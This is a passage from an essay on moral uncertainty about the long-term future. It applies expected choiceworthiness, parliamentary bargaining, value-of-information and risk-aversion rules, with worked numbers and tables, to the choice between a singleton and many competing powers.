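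The essay also compares two plans, giving equal credence to three theories. A cautious plan has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future. Giving extinction and the best future the same values in every theory makes the cautious plan far better, mainly because under one theory the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. Equalizing the theories' variance puts the cautious plan slightly ahead, while comparing the theories in pairs makes the ambitious plan far better.

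### Bargaining in an imaginary parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) avoids these comparisons by imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate before they vote. They believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This belief gives a majority a reason to bargain with a minority, because the majority thinks a bad option could win with only a few votes.

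If the two futures are the only options, the delegates have nothing to bargain over, so 60 linear delegates would outvote 40 square-root delegates and choose the singleton. But suppose five powers could divide the universe by treaty and use 10% of its resources to enforce the treaty. By the same method as before, this would be worth 0.09 on the linear view and about 0.19 on the square-root view. If each side voted for its favourite future instead, the linear delegates would expect 0.08 and the square-root delegates about 0.15, each by their own standard. Both groups therefore do better by voting for the treaty.

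With the treaty available, the three rules give different answers as credence changes:

| Credence in the linear view | Favourite theory | Expected choiceworthiness, without rescaling | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Many powers | Many powers | Treaty |
| 60% | Singleton | Treaty | Treaty |
| 85% | Singleton | Treaty | Singleton |

At 85%, the linear delegates' majority is so large that they would rather risk a vote than accept the treaty. The treaty still has higher expected choiceworthiness, because it loses only 0.01 on the linear view and gains 0.09 on the square-root view. Bargaining therefore produces compromises between evenly matched theories but may neglect a small minority with a lot at stake. Newberry and Ord reply that delegates could trade votes across several decisions, conceding those they care little about in exchange for support on those they care about most.

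Without such trades, a series of reasonable decisions can have a bad result. Suppose three theories have equal credence and three proposals are voted on separately. Each proposal is a gain of 1 on two theories and a loss of 3 on the third, which is a different theory each time. Two-thirds of the delegates approve each proposal, but together the three proposals are a net loss of 1 on every theory. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that rules that don't compare value across theories, including variance normalization, can generally fail in this way.

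Deciding everything at once would avoid this problem, but Newberry and Ord think a decision covering a whole lifetime would be too complex to work out. Founders writing a constitution for a civilization could at least decide several large questions together, such as who may settle space and how to treat digital minds.

### Do linear theories swamp the rest?

If the linear view has a thousand times as much at stake, someone with a credence of only 0.2% in it would still have to act on it. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, in which someone has a 1% credence that lying is infinitely wrong. By simple averaging, that person shouldn't lie even to save ten lives. But they should also give some credence to a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, and then the average is undefined.

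MacAskill and colleagues answer that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since there is a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They expect one solution to work for both cases but admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory one. Their answer shows that the problem is no worse for moral uncertainty than for factual uncertainty, but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose now. The parliament resists swamping because a theory gets no extra delegates for having more at stake. Newberry and Ord concede that avoiding swamping this way almost inevitably leads to inconsistent choices elsewhere.

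*No Easy Eutopia* tentatively accepts that unbounded views should have the most influence when all the options are better than extinction. But giving them that influence doesn't always favour a singleton. If a single ruler had only a 2% chance of good values, the singleton would be worth less on the linear view than even the wasteful competitive world. Someone who lets linear theories decide should therefore worry mostly about who would rule and how much competition would waste.

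### How sure is sure enough to lock in?

The singleton's score of 0.10 assumes that the decider is chosen at random. Someone who is certain of a theory and able to install it would expect a future worth close to 1, and so have a strong reason to lock it in. But if ten people hold incompatible theories and each is 90% sure, at most one of them can be right. An outsider with no reason to favor any of them should give each theory at most a 10% chance.

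People who are less sure can gain by waiting. MacAskill and colleagues calculate the value of moral information, meaning experiences, arguments or anything else that should change someone's moral beliefs. Such information has value only if it might change what the person does. In the original choice between two futures, someone with a 60% credence in the linear view would choose many powers now, with an expected value of 0.118. If they could first learn for certain which view was right, the expected value would rise to 0.148.

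Under competition, a singleton might become impossible once rival settlers have left for other stars, so the choice may be lost before anyone has learned enough to make it. Waiting is still worthwhile if the risk of losing the choice is no higher than the figure in the last column.

| Credence in the linear view | Expected value of choosing now | Expected value of learning first | Acceptable risk of losing the choice |
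|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.118 | 0.148 | Any |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.124 | 60% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.106 | About 13% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | None |

At 60%, the person loses nothing by waiting, because competition would bring about the future they would have chosen anyway. At 95%, the likely gain from waiting is so small that even a modest risk of losing the singleton outweighs it. Waiting could also carry the opposite risk, that a rival imposes a singleton while everyone else is still thinking.

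Waiting also helps only if later choosers are likely to know better, so a long reflection is much easier to justify to people who are less confident in their own view. Suppose later choosers identify the right view with the same probability whichever view is right, and then act on it. Someone with a 60% credence in the linear view should let them choose if that probability is above about 62%, but someone with a 95% credence should do so only if it is above about 89%.

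Learning more can be worthwhile even for someone who is nearly certain which theory is right, if much more is at stake under the unlikely theory. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of the head of a charitable foundation who is 99% sure that hens' living conditions don't matter. If they do matter, helping hens would do 38 times as much good as her best alternative. She should be willing to spend about 27% of a $10 million budget to learn the truth for certain, or 18.5% to consult arguments that are right nine times out of ten. People who are almost sure that digital minds can't suffer are in a similar position, because a mistake could affect most of the minds that will ever exist.

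### Risk aversion and spreading the bet

The calculations so far have used plain averages. Someone who is risk-averse gives extra weight to bad outcomes, which is different from thinking that extra resources add less and less value. MacAskill and colleagues use plain averages by default, but are open to philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, which allows for risk aversion. In a simple version, we square the chance of getting something better than the worst outcome. A singleton with a 10% chance of a future worth 1, and otherwise 0, then scores 0.01 instead of 0.1. A world of many powers that reliably produces 0.05 still scores 0.05, so a risk-averse person could prefer it even if they were certain of the linear view.

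However, a risk-averse person might prefer a mediocre but safe ruler to many competing powers that had even a modest chance of destroying one another or creating vast suffering.

People can also hedge by dividing resources between theories in proportion to their credence in each. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way among the charities that different theories favor. Suppose the linear and square-root views call for incompatible uses of the universe. A proportional split would give 60% of the galaxies to the linear use and 40% to the square-root use. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, with both views on the original scale, would give the square-root use only about 11%. That share already achieves a third of everything possible on the square-root view, while each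 extra galaxy for the linear use adds as much as the last.

Many powers might divide the universe this way without anyone planning it, but only if they hold different theories and competition doesn't make them alike. A singleton whose founders were unsure could divide its galaxies deliberately, but the division would last only as long as the singleton remained willing to support using some galaxies in ways it thought were probably wrong.
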